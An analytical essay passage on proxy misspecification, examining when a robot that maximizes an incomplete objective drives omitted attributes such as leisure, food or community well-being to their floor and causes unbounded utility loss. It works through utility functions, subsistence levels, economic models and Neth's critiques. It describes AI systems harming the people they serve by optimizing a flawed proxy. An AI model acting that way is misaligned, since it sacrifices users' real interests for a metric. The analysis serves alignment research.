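Along any straight line away from a state, resource use rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of distance if no attribute falls, so the states soon exceed the resource limit. Some attributes must therefore fall to free resources for others. The sensitivity of those that rise goes to zero, while the sensitivity of those that fall stays the same or increases. Eventually, each unit of resources moved adds less than some small amount to the person's utility and removes more than some larger amount. The third condition ensures that the amount of resources moved keeps growing with distance,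 so the losses add up without limit.

Unbounded loss does not require infinite marginal utility. Suppose a parent has €20,000 to divide between the bank accounts of two children, and either account can be overdrawn. A balance of s thousand euros adds ln(1 + s) to the parent's utility if s is positive and adds s itself if s is negative, so marginal utility never exceeds 1. With €10,000 in each account, total utility is 4.8. A program that maximizes the first child's balance overdraws the second account to its limit. If the limit is €30,000, utility falls to −26, and if it is €300,000, utility falls to −294. Any increasing concave function defined for all real numbers also falls without bound as its argument decreases, because it never exceeds its tangent lines, which go to minus infinity on the left.

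The paper's theorems do not depend on an Inada condition at zero. Proposition 1 includes something like the condition at infinity, since it requires sensitivity to vanish as an attribute grows. But the model treats zero like any other attribute value, and U is finite at every state, so no attribute has a singular point. The utility function ln x does not qualify, because it is undefined for x ≤ 0.

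### Logarithms in the model

Logarithmic utility qualifies after a change of variables. Suppose a person divides a budget M among several goods, with amounts xᵢ that cannot be negative, and has the utility function

U = Σ wᵢ·ln xᵢ,

where the weights wᵢ are positive. Let zᵢ = ln xᵢ, and treat the z's as the attributes. Then xᵢ = e^(zᵢ), and the problem becomes

U = Σ wᵢ·zᵢ, with the constraint Σ e^(zᵢ) − M ≤ 0.

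Utility is now linear and defined for all real numbers. The cost is a sum of exponentials, which is continuous and rises with every zᵢ, as the model requires. As xᵢ falls towards its floor of zero, zᵢ falls towards minus infinity, so the new attributes have no floor.

Engineers use the same substitution to turn some optimization problems into convex ones, which computers can solve reliably. *Disciplined geometric programming* (Agrawal, Diamond and Boyd, 2019) applies it to a class of problems with positive variables that appear in the design of circuits and aircraft. Taking logarithms turns products of powers into linear functions and sums into sums of exponentials. Maximizing the Cobb–Douglas function x^a·y^b under a budget belongs to this class, and its transformed version is the problem above, with weights a and b.

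The compactness condition now takes two lines to check. Let W be the sum of the weights.

- If a state is affordable, then e^(zᵢ) ≤ M, so zᵢ ≤ ln M for every i.
- If it is also worth at least u, then for every k, w_k·z_k ≥ u − (W − w_k)·ln M, because the other terms of U add up to at most (W − w_k)·ln M.

Each attribute therefore has an upper and a lower limit, so the set of states is bounded. By Theorem 2, optimizing any proxy that omits one of the goods makes true utility fall without bound. Because the new attributes have no floor, this happens in a single world, and no series of worlds with ever lower floors is needed. Theorem 1 does not apply, because the robot's path never converges to a state. If the proxy is x, the robot comes ever closer to spending the whole budget on x, but if it spent the whole budget that way, another attribute would be minus infinity.

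Neth's example has the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. If X = 2^x and Y = 2^y, this becomes a budget of 20 for X and Y, with the logarithmic utility function log₂ X + log₂ Y. Neth requires y to be at least zero, so Y cannot fall below 1 and the robot causes only a mild loss.

The logarithm does not satisfy Proposition 1, however. The proposition requires the marginal cost of zᵢ to stay above some positive η, but here that cost is e^(zᵢ), which goes to zero as zᵢ falls. The parent's program can raise one balance forever by deepening the other overdraft, whereas a robot with a budget of 100 can take at most 100 from the omitted good, and it gains less as the remaining amount shrinks. The loss is still unbounded because utility falls without limit as the robot takes the last fraction of a unit.

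A NeurIPS referee for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper wondered whether its results were "just nonlinear warps of the linear utility versions", but guessed that this was not quite true. It is true for utility functions that add up one increasing term per attribute, because utility becomes a plain sum when each term is treated as a new variable. For √x + √y with a budget of 100, the new variables are the square roots, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

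The recommender's constraint has this form. If each squared attribute is treated as a good, the designer has square-root utility for four goods and a budget of 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the example as a case of Theorem 2, but a sum of squares rises with each attribute only while the attributes are positive, so their floors cannot be below zero. With floors at zero, the designer's utility cannot fall below 10 once the whole budget is in use. Whether the loss is unlimited depends on an attribute's utility at its floor, which is zero for the square root and minus infinity for the logarithm.

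### Three utility functions and one budget

The table shows what happens when a robot divides a budget of 100 between x and y and maximizes x alone. For all three utility functions, the best division is 50 each.

| | √x + √y | ln x + ln y | −1/x − 1/y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best division, x = y = 50 | 14.14 | 7.82 | −0.04 |
| y = 1 | 10.95 | 4.60 | −1.01 |
| y = 0.01 | 10.10 | 0.00 | −100 |
| y = 0.000001 | 10.00 | −9.21 | −1,000,000 |
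| Limit as y goes to 0 | 10 | −∞ | −∞ |

All three functions have infinite marginal utility at zero, but only two allow unbounded loss. With square-root utility, a person can lose at most 4.14 units, however long the robot continues. In the variables ln x and ln y, square-root utility fails the compactness condition because ln y can fall without limit while utility stays at 10 or above. An Inada condition therefore does not guarantee unbounded loss.

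Among the CRRA functions that fall without bound, the logarithm falls the most slowly. Each time y falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the person loses 4.6 units of utility. To bring utility down to −100, the robot would have to reduce y to about 10^(−45) with the logarithm, but only to 0.01 with −1/x − 1/y.

A smaller weight on y slows the fall further. Suppose the person cares a hundred times less about y than about x, so that true utility is ln x + 0.01·ln y. The best division gives y about 1% of the budget, and cutting y to a millionth of a unit lowers utility by only 0.13. A loss of 10 units would require y to be about 10^(−435). Theorem 2 still applies because it does not depend on the size of the weights. A designer could therefore be right that omitting y does almost no harm at any level of y that will ever occur, even though the loss is unbounded in the theorem's sense.

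Meanwhile, the gains to the proxy shrink toward zero. As y falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, the robot raises x from 99.99 to 99.999999, an improvement of 0.01%. Under the logarithm, this lowers the person's utility by more than they would gain by going from one unit of each attribute to the best division of the 100 units. Under −1/x − 1/y, it lowers their utility by almost a million. The robot makes the exchange because its objective does not include this loss.

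### Why the Inada condition gives no protection

The Inada condition keeps a person who maximizes true utility away from zero. With logarithmic utility and y = 0.01, the marginal utility of y is about 10,000 times that of x, so the person moves resources back to y.

This pull towards y affects a maximizer only through its objective. The proof by Aliprantis and colleagues that the best plan always includes some consumption applies only to a maximizer whose objective contains u(c). For a robot that maximizes x, the marginal value of y is zero whether y is 50 or 0.000001, however steep the person's utility has become. The steepness that keeps a true maximizer away from y = 0 therefore doesn't protect a person whose robot maximizes a proxy, and it makes that person's loss larger. Of the functions in the table, −1/x − 1/y pulls a true maximizer back hardest and also has the worst outcomes when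 the robot maximizes x.

A proxy that includes y with the wrong weight still gives the robot some incentive to preserve y. If the robot maximizes ln x + 0.01·ln y when the person gives both goods equal weight, it stops at y = 0.99, where true utility is 4.59, a loss of 3.2. But this only helps if the weight isn't too far off. With a weight of 10^(−8), the robot leaves about a millionth of a unit of y.

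*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* proves a general version for worlds in which the attributes are bounded and utility is finite everywhere. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. There is a proxy that includes every attribute and drives true utility to η or below if and only if some efficient state has a true utility of η or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant's software uses a proxy that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet optimizing one such proxy sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one. Omitting an attribute is worse in one respect, because every proxy without it has the same defect.

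### What the result takes for granted

The claim that omitting one attribute leads to unbounded loss uses all of the following premises.

- A fixed list of real-valued attributes determines how good the world is, and more of each is better.
- All attributes compete for one budget.
- The proxy leaves out at least one attribute entirely and never changes.
- The robot carries the optimization to its limit, and nothing else changes the world.
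- The floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, and true utility is unbounded below on the scale that measures the loss.

Another referee doubted the first premise, arguing that human preferences over broad tasks often involve several objectives that do not combine into one number. The last premise raises the two hardest questions, about physical floors and changes of scale.

The program takes from the omitted attributes because they compete with the others for one budget. If Karim had a fixed salary and fixed hours, the program could not turn his leisure into money and would have no reason to reduce it. Attributes can also support each other. Suppose Karim cannot work unless he spends at least €8 a day on food. A program that plans for more than one day would then spend the €8, because otherwise he could not earn. In the model, the cost no longer rises with food below €8, so Theorem 1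 does not apply there. This protects Karim only up to the point where more food stops raising his earnings, and only while the money comes from his own work.

The premise that optimization goes to the limit matters because the early stages are often beneficial. Suppose true utility is ln x + ln y and a budget of 100 starts with 10 for x and 90 for y. As the robot raises x, true utility climbs from 6.80 to 7.82 at the even split, then falls back to 6.80 when x reaches 90. It drops below its starting value only as the robot moves the last 10 units from y to x.

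*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* models a robot of limited power as a "Boltzmann optimizer" with power k, which reaches each state with probability proportional to the state's initial probability times e^(kg), where g is the proxy's value. If all divisions of the budget are equally likely at first and the proxy is x, the average amount of y left is about 1/k. With logarithmic utility, average true utility is 7.2 with no optimization, 4.0 at k = 1, −0.6 at k = 100 and −5.2 at k = 10,000. Each hundredfold increase in k lowers it by another 4.6, so the loss has no limit but grows only with the logarithm of the robot's power.

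Optimizing with limited power can be better than not optimizing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves this for a different model, in which true reward always lies between −1 and 1, so losses are bounded. The paper defines catastrophe as a reward below a threshold that is no higher than what an agent could get while knowing nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. In this model, constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

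A robot may also lack full control of the world, and Neth observes that other causes could then keep an omitted attribute from reaching its floor. For example, if Karim's mother brings him dinner every evening, and the program can neither stop her nor sell the dinner, he will not starve. Neth adds that relying on such luck would be unwise, since outside events can also make matters worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, each of which drops one premise of the unbounded-loss result. The first requires the robot to hold every omitted attribute at its initial level. The designer can then use true utility with those levels filled in as the proxy, so every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The second updates the proxy at regular intervals. If the proxy always contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, and the robot does not waste resources, small enough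 steps raise true utility. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once, because it could destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. Combining the remedies leads to the best state. For example, suppose a person values three goods logarithmically and has 10, 30 and 60 units of them. The robot first divides the 70 units of the scarcest and the most plentiful good equally, which gives 35, 30 and 35. It then does the same with the 30 and one of the 35s, and so approaches 33⅓ of each. Both remedies demand a lot of information. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility, but used a proxy because that was impossible. A referee pointed out that holding attributes fixed can itself do damage. If the height of a growing tree is an omitted attribute, the robot has to keep cutting the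 tree.

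## How low the physical floor has to be

Theorem 2 gives unbounded loss only if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. For example, a budgeting program whose objective omits leisure still cannot push Karim below his physical floor of 8 hours of free time a day. His preferences set the singular point, where his utility falls to minus infinity, and it can lie below the floor, on it or above it. When utility has a singular point, its position relative to the floor determines how much a person can lose.

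### Floors above, at and below the singular point

The logarithm of CORE Econ's utility function for Karim is 2·ln(t − 6) + ln(c − 45), where t is hours of free time and c is daily spending in euros. It falls without bound as free time drops toward 6 hours or spending drops toward €45. At a wage of €30 an hour, his best day has 17 free hours and €210 to spend, which gives him a log utility of 9.9.

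The physical floor on leisure lies above the point where utility falls without bound. If a program maximizes Karim's spending and leaves leisure out of its objective, he works 16 hours and spends €480. His utility falls by 2.4 units to 7.5, and a more powerful program could not reduce it further.

Suppose instead that Karim could manage on 6 hours of free time, so that the floor and the singular point coincide. His utility is −2.0 when the program leaves him 6 hours and 1 minute, and −10.2 when it leaves him 6 hours and 1 second. It falls without limit as his free time approaches 6 hours.

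The floor on spending is zero, below its singular point of €45. A program that maximizes free time and leaves out spending keeps cutting Karim's working hours. With two hours of work he has €60 and a utility of 8.3. As his work falls to an hour and a half, his spending falls to €45 and his utility to minus infinity. The program keeps cutting because it can still gain another hour and a half of free time. Below €45 the formula requires the logarithm of a negative number, so utility is undefined in states the program can reach. Theorem 2 does not cover this case, because it assumes a finite utility for every state.

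Economists often read the undefined region as death, but a person who can die has to rank death against other outcomes. If death has a finite utility, a life barely above the singular point is worse than death. Suppose death has a utility of −20 for Karim. With 16 free hours, he would rather die than live on less than €45 plus about 2 × 10^(−11) euros. If the spending term were −1/(c − 45) instead of a logarithm, he would rather die than live on less than about €45.04. Both ranges above €45 are too narrow to matter in practice. Giving death a utility of minus infinity would stop any life from ranking below death, but it would also make every risk of death infinitely bad.

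### When the floor protects the person

Neth gives an example in which true utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and both attributes have a floor of zero. If the world starts at x = 2 and y = 2, true utility is 4. A robot that maximizes x alone ends at y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, which raises true utility to about 4.25. Neth attributes this outcome to the lower bound, which keeps y from falling below zero.

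In the units X = 2^x and Y = 2^y, this is logarithmic utility for two goods that share a budget of 20, and true utility is log₂(XY). At the start there are 4 units of each good, so 12 units of the budget are idle. The robot puts all 12 into X and also moves 3 units from Y to X, which leaves 19 units of X and 1 unit of Y. True utility rises because 19 × 1 is more than 4 × 4. The person gains because the robot uses the idle resources, even though it divides the budget badly.

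A lower floor makes the product smaller. If the robot leaves an amount Y, the product is Y·(20 − Y), which is less than 16 when Y is below about 0.83. So in Neth's units, the proxy becomes harmful once the floor of y is below about −0.26. If the floor is −10, about a thousandth of a unit of Y remains and true utility ends at about −5.7.

The better off someone already is, the higher the floor has to be to protect them. If the world starts at x = y = 3, where true utility is 6, the robot does harm whenever the floor of y is below 2. At the best state, where x and y are both about 3.32, the robot does harm if the floor of y is anywhere below that value. Neth goes on to propose conditions that directly compare the floor with the starting state.

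### Subsistence levels

Floors are not the only thing that can move. In the 1940s Lawrence Klein and Herman Rubin proposed demand equations in which a household first buys a fixed minimum of each good and then divides what is left in fixed proportions. Roy Geary worked out the utility function behind these equations around 1950, and Richard Stone fitted them to British spending data in 1954. The function is now called Stone–Geary utility:

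U = Σ βᵢ·ln(xᵢ − mᵢ),

where mᵢ is the subsistence level of good i and the weights βᵢ add up to 1. On the best plan, the last euro spent on each good adds the same utility, so a household spends pᵢmᵢ on each good, where pᵢ is its price, plus a share βᵢ of the remaining money. Suppose the subsistence level of food is €5 a day, its weight is 0.2, and everything else has no subsistence level. A household with €25 a day spends €9 on food, or 36%. With €105 it spends €25, or 24%. Unlike a sum of plain logarithms, the function therefore fits Engel's finding about poorer families.

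Stone–Geary utility moves the singular point for food from zero to a subsistence level, here €5, which is an amount that a real person can have. A program can therefore do unlimited harm without fully maximizing its proxy. Suppose Karim has €100 and the program maximizes his spending on everything except food. With plain logarithms, his utility falls to minus infinity only as that spending approaches €100. With a subsistence level of €5, it does so as the spending approaches €95, so a program that gets within 4% of the proxy's maximum has already passed the singular point.

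Development economists use this function because very poor people can hardly save. Steger (2000), in *Economic growth with subsistence consumption*, defines utility only for consumption at or above subsistence, which he describes as the amount needed to sustain life. He uses a simple growth model in which output is proportional to capital. The saving rate is the willingness to save, which depends on patience and the return on capital, multiplied by the ability to save, (k − k̄)/k, where k is capital per person and k̄ is the amount that just supports subsistence. With his parameters, a country whose capital is 10% above k̄ saves about 4% of its net output, and one with ten times k̄ saves 42%. A country that starts with less than 1% of its capital above the subsistence level needs nearly 200 years to close half the gap to its long-run growth rate.

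In the same model, an economy can fall below its singular point even if people consume no more than subsistence. In Steger's example subsistence consumption is 2 units a year, and each unit of capital yields 0.05 units a year after people replace worn-out machines and equip the growing population. Supporting subsistence therefore takes 40 units of capital. An economy that starts with 36 can provide only 1.8 units a year without its capital shrinking. If people consume 2 units, capital falls by 0.2 in the first year, and the annual loss grows by 5% a year. After about 32 years the economy cannot produce 2 units even if nobody replaces any machines. Every possible plan ends below subsistence, so the utility function cannot rank them.

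Kraay and Raddatz (2005), in *Poverty Traps, Aid, and Growth*, find the same outcome in a model with diminishing returns. An economy that starts below a threshold runs down its capital until consumption is zero. They admit that it is hard to make economic sense of zero consumption in a model with an explicit subsistence level.

### Where the subsistence level lies

Nobody has located the singular point by observing utility fall towards it. Economists choose the subsistence level from budgets or poverty lines, or try several values. Ogaki, Ostry and Reinhart (1995), in *Saving Behavior in Low- and Middle-Income Developing Countries*, tried levels from $100 to $400 a year because they found the true value hard to assess. They chose the upper end to match the income of the poorest countries, since their formula makes no sense for a country with less than the subsistence level. Any study of living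 people has the same limit, because the estimated singular point has to be below the lowest consumption in the data.

The table compares several candidates. Steger quotes the two poverty lines and the nutritional estimate, which is based on George Stigler's 1945 work. Ogaki and his co-authors quote the Indian figure, and the last row comes from the World Bank's *Bottom coding for global poverty and inequality measurement*.

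| Basis | Dollars a year | Dollars a day | Prices of |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank's lower poverty line, 1990 | 275 | 0.75 | 1985 |
| World Bank's upper poverty line, 1990 | 370 | 1.01 | 1985 |
| Cheapest diet that meets nutritional needs | about 300 | 0.82 | 1980 |
| Estimate for India | 123 | 0.34 | 1985 |
| Cheapest diet with enough energy to survive | 88 | 0.24 | 2017 |

The survival diet, which might consist only of potatoes, is the cheapest even before adjusting for inflation, and adjusting would widen the gap. Most of the figures economists call subsistence are therefore well above what keeps a person alive.

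Kraay and Raddatz set subsistence at about $300 a year, the average consumption in 1996 in the Democratic Republic of Congo, then the poorest country in Africa. But many Congolese must have consumed less than that. If $300 were the singular point, their utility would be undefined, although they were alive and could rank their options as well as anyone else.

Kraay and Raddatz also found that a common subsistence level explains little of Africa's slow growth. In their model, a country with 1% more capital than the threshold takes 54 years to close half the gap to its steady state, compared with 12 years in a model without subsistence. The median African country takes only 17 years because it is far enough above the threshold. The model would fit the slow growth of most African countries only if each had its own subsistence level just below its consumption. These results are poor evidence for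 a singular point at $300, but they don't rule out a lower one that only the very poorest approach.

### Floors that statisticians and modellers set

People who calculate with functions of this kind usually set a floor above the singular point. Since 2024, the World Bank has replaced every reported income or consumption between zero and 25 cents a day with 25 cents, in 2017 prices. In 2021 prices the threshold is 28 cents, less than a tenth of the current poverty line of $3.00 a day in the World Bank's *Measuring Poverty*. The statisticians treat consumption figures below the cost of the survival diet as errors because nobody can eat for less, although a household can report no income for a while and live on savings.

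The floor matters because the Bank's Prosperity Gap averages $25 divided by each person's daily income, which rises near zero as steeply as −1/c falls. Suppose that in a country of 1,000 people, 999 have $50 a day and one reports a tenth of a cent. That one report raises the average from 0.5 to about 25, roughly what it would be if everyone lived on a dollar a day. With the floor, the average is 0.6. In actual data, Austria ranked 42nd of 46 countries without the floor and 14th with it, and Sweden went from 44th to 16th.

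The mean log deviation, an inequality measure that uses logarithms, reacts much less. The largest drop the floor causes is 6%, in Lesotho's 2002 survey. Before 2024 the Bank replaced zeros with 1 when calculating it, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

These floors come from surveys, which only cover living people. A robot whose objective omits food could cut someone's consumption below them, to 10 cents a day or to nothing.

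William Nordhaus's DICE, a model that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from climate change, also has a floor on consumption. It maximizes the total utility of consumption over several centuries, using CRRA utility with γ = 1.45, which falls without bound as consumption nears zero. In GAMS's *nordhausdice.py*, a published copy of the 2016 version, consumption per head must be at least 0.01 thousand dollars a year, or $10. Total world consumption must also be at least $2 trillion, or about $270 a head for 7.4 billion people, so the second limit is stricter. The model's utility for one person is about −2.8 at $270 a year and would be about −16.4 at $10.

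A comment in the code gives "stability" as the reason for both limits. They keep the solver, the program that searches for the best plan, from trying values at which the utility formula breaks down. The $270 figure is close to the subsistence estimates, but nothing in the code suggests that anyone chose it for that reason.

The limits also have little effect. The code caps warming at 12 °C, where the damage formula takes about 34% of output, and output starts at about $14,000 per person. Climate damage alone therefore cannot bring people anywhere near $270. Barrage and Nordhaus have since revised the model as DICE-2023 in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, with major changes to how it treats carbon, climate and discounting.

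A designer could use the same device on a robot by requiring a minimum amount of each good. For example, a robot might divide a budget of 100 between two goods that a person values logarithmically, but maximize only the first. A minimum of 10 for the second good limits the person's loss of utility, compared with the best division, to 1.0 unit. Even a minimum of 0.01 limits it to 7.8. But the designer has to name each good and be able to measure it.

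### The smallest possible amount

Physical goods have a floor because matter cannot be divided forever. Thirty grams of water contain about 10^24 molecules, so the smallest nonzero amount is about one part in 10^24. The table shows how much utility a person loses when a robot reduces a good from one unit to its smallest nonzero amount.

| Smallest amount, as a share of the whole | Loss under 2√x | Loss under ln x | Loss under −1/x |
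|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent out of €480 | 1.99 | 10.8 | 47,999 |
| 1 gram out of a tonne | 2.00 | 13.8 | 999,999 |
| 1 part in 10^24 | 2.00 | 55.3 | about 10^24 |

Under logarithmic utility, going from 10^24 molecules to one loses about 55 units, because ln(10^24) ≈ 55.3, so a robot that leaves at least one molecule cannot bring the loss to 100. Both the logarithm and −1/x are unbounded below, but for quantities of matter only −1/x gives enormous losses before the matter runs out.

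Cutting a good to one part in 10^24 loses about 55 units of logarithmic utility, which can still be more than anything could make up for. If two goods have equal weight, a person would need 10^24 times as much of the other good to compensate. If the reduced good has a hundredth of the other's weight, the loss is about 0.55 units, and 74% more of the other good fully makes up for it. With a floor at the smallest possible amount, omitting a minor attribute under logarithmic utility therefore does limited harm in every physically possible world.

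This calculation stops at one molecule, but a robot could take that one too. The logarithm would then fall from −55.3 to minus infinity, so the person's infinite loss would come entirely from the last molecule of water. The rule that equal proportional cuts do equal harm was already doubtful for a few cents' worth of food, and it is not believable for single molecules. The shifted logarithm ln(x + t), with t as small as one molecule, removes the infinite drop. It is indistinguishable from ln x at any amount a person would notice, and the loss at zero is about 55 units.

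### Attributes with no natural zero

Trust and community well-being have no obvious zero, unlike food and money. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, community well-being enters utility as a number that the robot drives down. Somebody has to decide what that number measures before anyone can say how low it can go.

Suppose a town council asks residents how much they trust their neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 10, and assumes that utility is the logarithm of the answer. Utility then falls to minus infinity at the lowest answer. If the council had numbered the same eleven boxes from 1 to 11, going from the highest answer to the lowest would reduce utility by ln 11, or about 2.4 units, even though nothing about the town had changed. Everybody agrees on what zero euros means, but the level of trust at which utility falls to minus infinity can depend on an arbitrary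 choice of numbers.

Relations in the town can also be worse than the lowest box indicates. Residents who all tick 0 may be strangers who ignore each other, and feuds could still make relations worse. A measure such as the share of residents who trust their neighbours has the same defect, since it cannot go below 0% however badly people treat each other.

In the recommender example, each attribute uses an amount of users' attention equal to its square, so a level of zero uses the least, and making well-being negative uses attention just as raising it does. A robot that maximizes revenue and engagement quality would therefore have no reason to push well-being below zero. This assumption fits a platform where hostility is as hard to produce as friendliness, but not one where angry users watch more advertisements. There, every further step into hostility earns revenue, and the robot stops only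 when people cannot become more hostile or when they leave. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell list polarization and addiction among the harms that engagement metrics contribute to, and neither has a known lowest point.

The council could use residents' trade-offs to get around the missing zero. It could describe the worst relations the town might plausibly reach and ask residents whether any rise in income would make up for them. If they say some finite rise would, then the bad state with that income is exactly as good to them as the present one, so its utility must also be finite. If they say no income would be enough, trust is essential in their ranking, though a ranking alone cannot show whether the loss is infinite.

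## Whether unbounded loss survives a change of utility scale

For any number of goods and any positive weights, the Cobb–Douglas function ∏ xᵢ^(wᵢ) and the sum of logarithms Σ wᵢ·ln xᵢ rank states with some of each good in the same way, because the first is the exponential of the second. But only the sum falls without bound as a good nears zero, since the product never falls below zero. If a robot divides a budget of 100 between two goods, x and y, and maximizes x alone, it drives y to zero, so the person's loss has a limit on the Cobb–Douglas scale but not on the logarithmic one.

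### One ranking on four scales

The four utility functions in this table all rank states in the same way.

| Amount of y left | xy | ln(xy) | −1/(xy) | xy/(1 + xy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 7.82 | −0.0004 | 0.9996 |
| 1 | 99 | 4.60 | −0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −10,000 | 0.0001 |
| limit at zero | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | 0 |

Within each row, the robot's effect on the world is the same. The largest possible loss is 2,500 units on one scale and just under 1 on another, and it has no limit on the other two. A person with any of these utility functions would make the same choices as long as none of them involved risk.

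Some of the harm appears on every utility scale. As y nears zero, the robot's state eventually becomes worse than any given state with some of both goods. For example, a state with a thousandth of a unit of each good has xy equal to one millionth. Once y falls below about 10^(−8), the person would prefer that state to the robot's, even though the robot's includes almost 100 units of x. The compensation the person would need also grows without limit. With a millionth of a unit of y, they would need 2.5 billion units of x to be as well off as with an even split of the budget.

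Under √x + √y, the robot's path ends at a utility of 10, which is better than 81 units of x with half a unit of y, worth 9.7. No increasing rescaling can make this loss unlimited, because the robot's path stays above whatever number the new scale gives to the state worth 9.7. A change of scale can turn any unbounded loss into a bounded one, but it can do the reverse only if the robot's path eventually falls below every state to which the scale assigns a finite number.

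### Neth's objection to compactness

The 2020 theorem on unbounded loss depends on the compactness condition. This requires that, for every number u, the affordable states with utility at least u form a closed and bounded set when physical floors are ignored. Neth asks which changes of utility scale preserve this condition.

Unbounded loss survives a change in the utility scale's zero and unit. If v = a·u + k with a positive, then v is at least r exactly when u is at least (r − k)/a. The condition therefore applies to the same sets for both functions, with different thresholds. For Neth, this means that anyone who accepts compactness must assume a utility scale that is unique except for its zero and unit.

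The proof shows that such changes preserve the condition, but other changes do too. Cubing u is one example, since u³ is at least r exactly when u is at least the cube root of r. More generally, any continuous increasing rescaling preserves the condition if it falls without bound as u does. Rescalings that level off at a lower bound destroy it. Compactness therefore requires utility to have no lower bound, but it does not require a fully cardinal scale.

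Neth proves this requirement by contradiction. Suppose u never falls below some number r. Then every affordable state is worth at least r, so compactness would require the set of affordable states to be bounded. But cost rises with every attribute, so an affordable state stays affordable however far an attribute falls. The set is therefore unbounded, and compactness fails.

Neth's counterexample keeps the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and the floors of zero, but replaces the true utility x + y with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−(x + y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid ranks states in the same order as x + y, so the best state stays the same. A robot that maximizes x still ends in the corner where y is zero. But compactness holds for x + y and fails for the sigmoid. Neth concludes that compactness does not explain why proxies fail, and finds it implausible to rule out every utility function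 with a limit on how bad things can get.

The example shows that harm can occur without compactness, but not that the harm is large. On the sigmoid scale, the robot's corner is worth 0.986 and the best state 0.999. If the floor on y were −100 instead of zero, the robot would end at a utility of practically 0, a loss of almost the full length of the scale.

A small change to the condition would meet much of the objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require the set of affordable states with utility at least u to be closed and bounded for every real number u, including numbers lower than any the utility function can reach. For xy, one such number is u = −1, since every state has a higher utility than that. The condition could instead require that, for every state r, the affordable states at least as good as r form a closed and bounded set. It would then depend only on how the utility function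 ranks states, so every increasing rescaling would preserve it, and the sigmoid would pass.

The 2020 proof still works if "at least as good as r" replaces "worth at least u" throughout. It then shows that, for any state r, a robot that optimizes an incomplete proxy to its limit ends up somewhere worse than r if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. This version keeps the theorem's claim about how states rank but drops its claim about the size of the loss. It still depends on low floors, which is Neth's other complaint about compactness.

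### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth prefers to base the argument on a different premise. Maximizing a proxy pushes every omitted attribute to its minimum, so if such a world is bad, maximizing the proxy is bad. Compactness was meant to explain why such a world is bad, but Neth proposes two other explanations that don't require value to be unbounded below.

Minimal Balance requires at least one omitted attribute to be above its floor in every feasible state where true utility is highest. Under this condition, a state that maximizes the proxy cannot be a best state. Karim's best day, for example, has 17 free hours, and his floor is 8, so a budgeting program that omits leisure cannot give him that day. Neth supports the condition by analogy to bargaining. If each attribute were a person with a claim on fixed resources, the proxy would represent only some of them, and a fair bargain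 would leave something for the others.

Minimal Balance mentions only the best states, so it still holds after any rescaling that keeps the same states best, even one that reorders all the others. Someone who accepts it need not believe that every pair of states can be ranked. It is also independent of compactness. The sigmoid example satisfies Minimal Balance but not compactness. For an example that satisfies compactness but not Minimal Balance, Neth changes the constraint to 2^(x+3) + 2^y ≤ 20 and true utility to x + 2y, with both floors at zero. Increasing x uses up so much of the limit of 20 that the person would choose x ≈ −0.26 if the floor allowed it. The best feasible state therefore has x at zero, and a robot that maximizes y alone takes the person there.

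Falling short of the best state may be no great loss, since few people are in that state to begin with. Actual Balance therefore compares the outcome with the starting state. It requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Optimizing the proxy then leaves the person worse off than if nobody had switched the robot on. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its publication count. The department might gain by publishing more papers of slightly less significance, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make its research as successful as it was before.

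Whether Actual Balance holds depends on where a person starts. CORE Econ gives Karim the utility function (t − 6)²(c − 45), where t is his daily free hours and c is his daily spending in euros. With 8 free hours he can spend at most €480, which gives him a utility of 1,740. If he starts with 17 free hours and €210, his utility is 19,965, and Actual Balance holds. If he starts by working only 1.7 hours a day, he has 22.3 free hours and €51, and his utility is about 1,594. Actual Balance then fails, because a program that ignores his leisure improves his life even though it makes him work 16 hours a day. Neth defends the condition with the idea of Chesterton's fence, that people should not tear down an arrangement before they know why it exists. That presumption is reasonable when the status quo is tolerable but weak when it is bad.

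Actual Balance still holds under every strictly increasing rescaling because it depends only on how pairs of states rank. Karim's scores of 19,965 and 1,740 become 9.9 and 7.5 on the logarithmic scale and 27.1 and 12.0 on the cube-root scale, in the same order. Actual Balance also implies Minimal Balance, since a best state is at least as good as the start and is therefore better than any state with that attribute at its floor.

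If a person ranks combinations of two goods by their product xy, Actual Balance always holds. Any state missing either good scores zero, which is worse than any starting state with some of both. So the logarithm's ranking is enough to show that omitting either good eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, without using the value of minus infinity.

### Harm without a size

The two Balance conditions imply that there is harm, but not that it is large. Take the constraint 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 again, with true utility x + y and a robot that ends with a utility of about 4.248. If the world starts at x = y = 3, the loss is about 1.75. If it starts at x = y = 2.125, where utility is 4.25, the loss is 0.002. Actual Balance holds in both cases.

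Neth measures size separately, with two quantities:

- Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy.
- Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state that maximizes the proxy.

In the example, the ideal loss is about 2.4. Finding out and maximizing true utility is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.4 units of utility, and the proxy is better if it uses up more. As Neth says, this comparison requires a scale that is unique up to its zero and unit. The ordinal conditions therefore support a warning about proxies, but a designer deciding how much to give up to avoid them needs a cardinal scale.

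### Bounded value and a proxy that mentions everything

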